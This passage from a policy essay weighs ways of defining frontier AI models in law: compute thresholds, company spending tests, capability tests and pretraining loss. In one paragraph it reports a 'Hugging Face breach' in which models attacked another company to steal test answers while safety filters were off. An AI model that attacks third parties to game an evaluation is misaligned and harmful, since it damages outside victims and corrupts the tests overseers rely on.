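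A federal law could set one compute threshold for the whole United States, but the existing draft, the July 2026 text of the Frontier Act, copies the states' definition and does not lower the threshold. Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision sets a federal floor for AI legislation and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. A floor would normally let states adopt stricter rules, so California could still adopt a threshold of 10^25.

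### Compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that California use compute only as an initial filter. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, their final report took a firmer position on this than the draft because developers keep changing how they train models. Newsom had made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

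LawAI, a legal research institute, defended thresholds in its comments on the draft report. It argued that governments set numerical thresholds in every other field, even though few characteristics change abruptly at a particular number, and that thresholds help keep rules proportionate. It also warned that better algorithms could make compute thresholds obsolete.

A compute threshold used as a filter has to be low enough to include the models that need closer review. California's 10^26 threshold apparently excludes many of the Claude models released in 2026, and the state has no second step for adding a model that falls below it. The EU's system is closer to what Bommasani and colleagues recommended, since its threshold is lower, a provider can contest the result, and the Commission can designate a smaller model. This system creates more work for officials, who need staff able to judge what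 a model can do.

Errors in counting compute also matter less when the threshold is a filter followed by a second step. If a provider's estimate is 20 per cent too low, a threshold in a legal definition may exempt the model completely. If regulators can also designate models, they can still examine this one based on its test results.

### Tests based on the company

Some proposals would regulate companies by size or spending. California and New York already do this in part, because their main duties apply only to companies with both a frontier model and $500 million in revenue. Michigan's House Bill 4668 does not use compute as a criterion. It covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

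Michigan's bill could cover DeepSeek because of its spending, even though DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the training compute set by the EU's threshold. DeepSeek put the model's training cost at about $5.6 million, just above Michigan's threshold for a single model. Whether the bill would cover the company would then depend on its total spending, which outsiders have disputed.

Spending tests are also less affected by better algorithms. If a company that spends $100 million a year finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, it will probably spend the same money on a better model, and the law will still cover it. Under a compute threshold, the company could escape coverage by training an equally good model with half the operations.

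Auditors already check a company's revenue and total spending, so these figures are easier to verify than a count of operations. The cost of a single model is harder to establish. A company that owns its chips must decide how much of their purchase price to assign to each training run, while a company that rents them pays a market price. Two developers could therefore report different costs for the same number of operations. Exchange rates and electricity prices add further differences between countries.

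The more serious weakness of using revenue is that a small company can have a capable model. If a start-up downloads an open model and improves it with a few million dollars of reinforcement learning, the company's revenue is a poor guide to what the new model can do. Reason Foundation also warns that if five or ten more states write their own definitions, developers will face a confusing patchwork, and it recommends following common national and international standards.

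### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring risk, and companies already act on them. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a level at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security, a decision that did not require knowing how many operations had gone into training.

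A regulator that adopted such a test would have to choose the tasks and the pass mark. The result also depends on how the tester runs the model. A model with tools, many attempts and a long time to reason can pass a test that the same model fails when it answers immediately. Two countries would get comparable results only if they agreed on these conditions as well as the tasks.

In the Hugging Face breach, the models attacked another company to get the answers to a test, so a high score may reflect cheating instead of skill. The breach also showed that testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, especially when the developer has switched off the safety filters. A regulator that required more of these tests would have to set standards for containing them.

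Unlike a compute estimate, a capability test cannot trigger precautions before training starts. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer may already be using it internally. A law could deal with this by requiring tests at several points during training and using planned compute to determine which runs need them.

### Pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would stop at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. He intended the limits to slow development, but a legislature could also use a loss value to decide which models a law covers.

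Unlike compute, loss accounts for gains in training efficiency. If a better method lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the operations, the model still counts as equally advanced when measured by loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that loss was exactly the right metric but considered it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains have driven so much of the recent acceleration.

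Checking a model's loss would also take little computation. An inspector with the base model could run it on a secret text and calculate the loss. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, a text of 10 million tokens would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about an hour and a half at 40 per cent utilisation. Repeating 1 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP training run would take 500,000 times as many operations. However, the inspector would have to be sure that the company had handed over the right base model, since companies usually release only the finished version.

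Loss is currently difficult to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, so another developer's loss would be measured on different text. Companies also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Regulators would need a common text that no developer had trained on, and a unit that does not depend on tokens, such as loss per character.

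Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could manipulate a model's measured perplexity. They argue that it must be possible to build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would assign tiny probabilities to words containing the letter, which would raise its loss on ordinary text. If its loss were 10 points higher on 1 per cent of tokens, its average loss would rise by 0.1, almost four times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's measure.

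A fixed loss limit could also go out of date quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement equal to the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would take about 15 months at the earlier rate and two months at the later rate.

The largest gap is that pretraining loss does not measure reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Two of these, as Lorica summarises them, are that developers would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. If a law used loss to decide which models it covers, a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and get the remaining capability from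 later stages.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be useful but weaker than other ways of slowing development, and would include it only alongside other measures. A law that combined a loss value with total training compute would fill one gap in each metric, because compute includes reinforcement learning and loss reflects better pretraining methods. Neither metric would include the extra inference compute a user spends on a difficult question.
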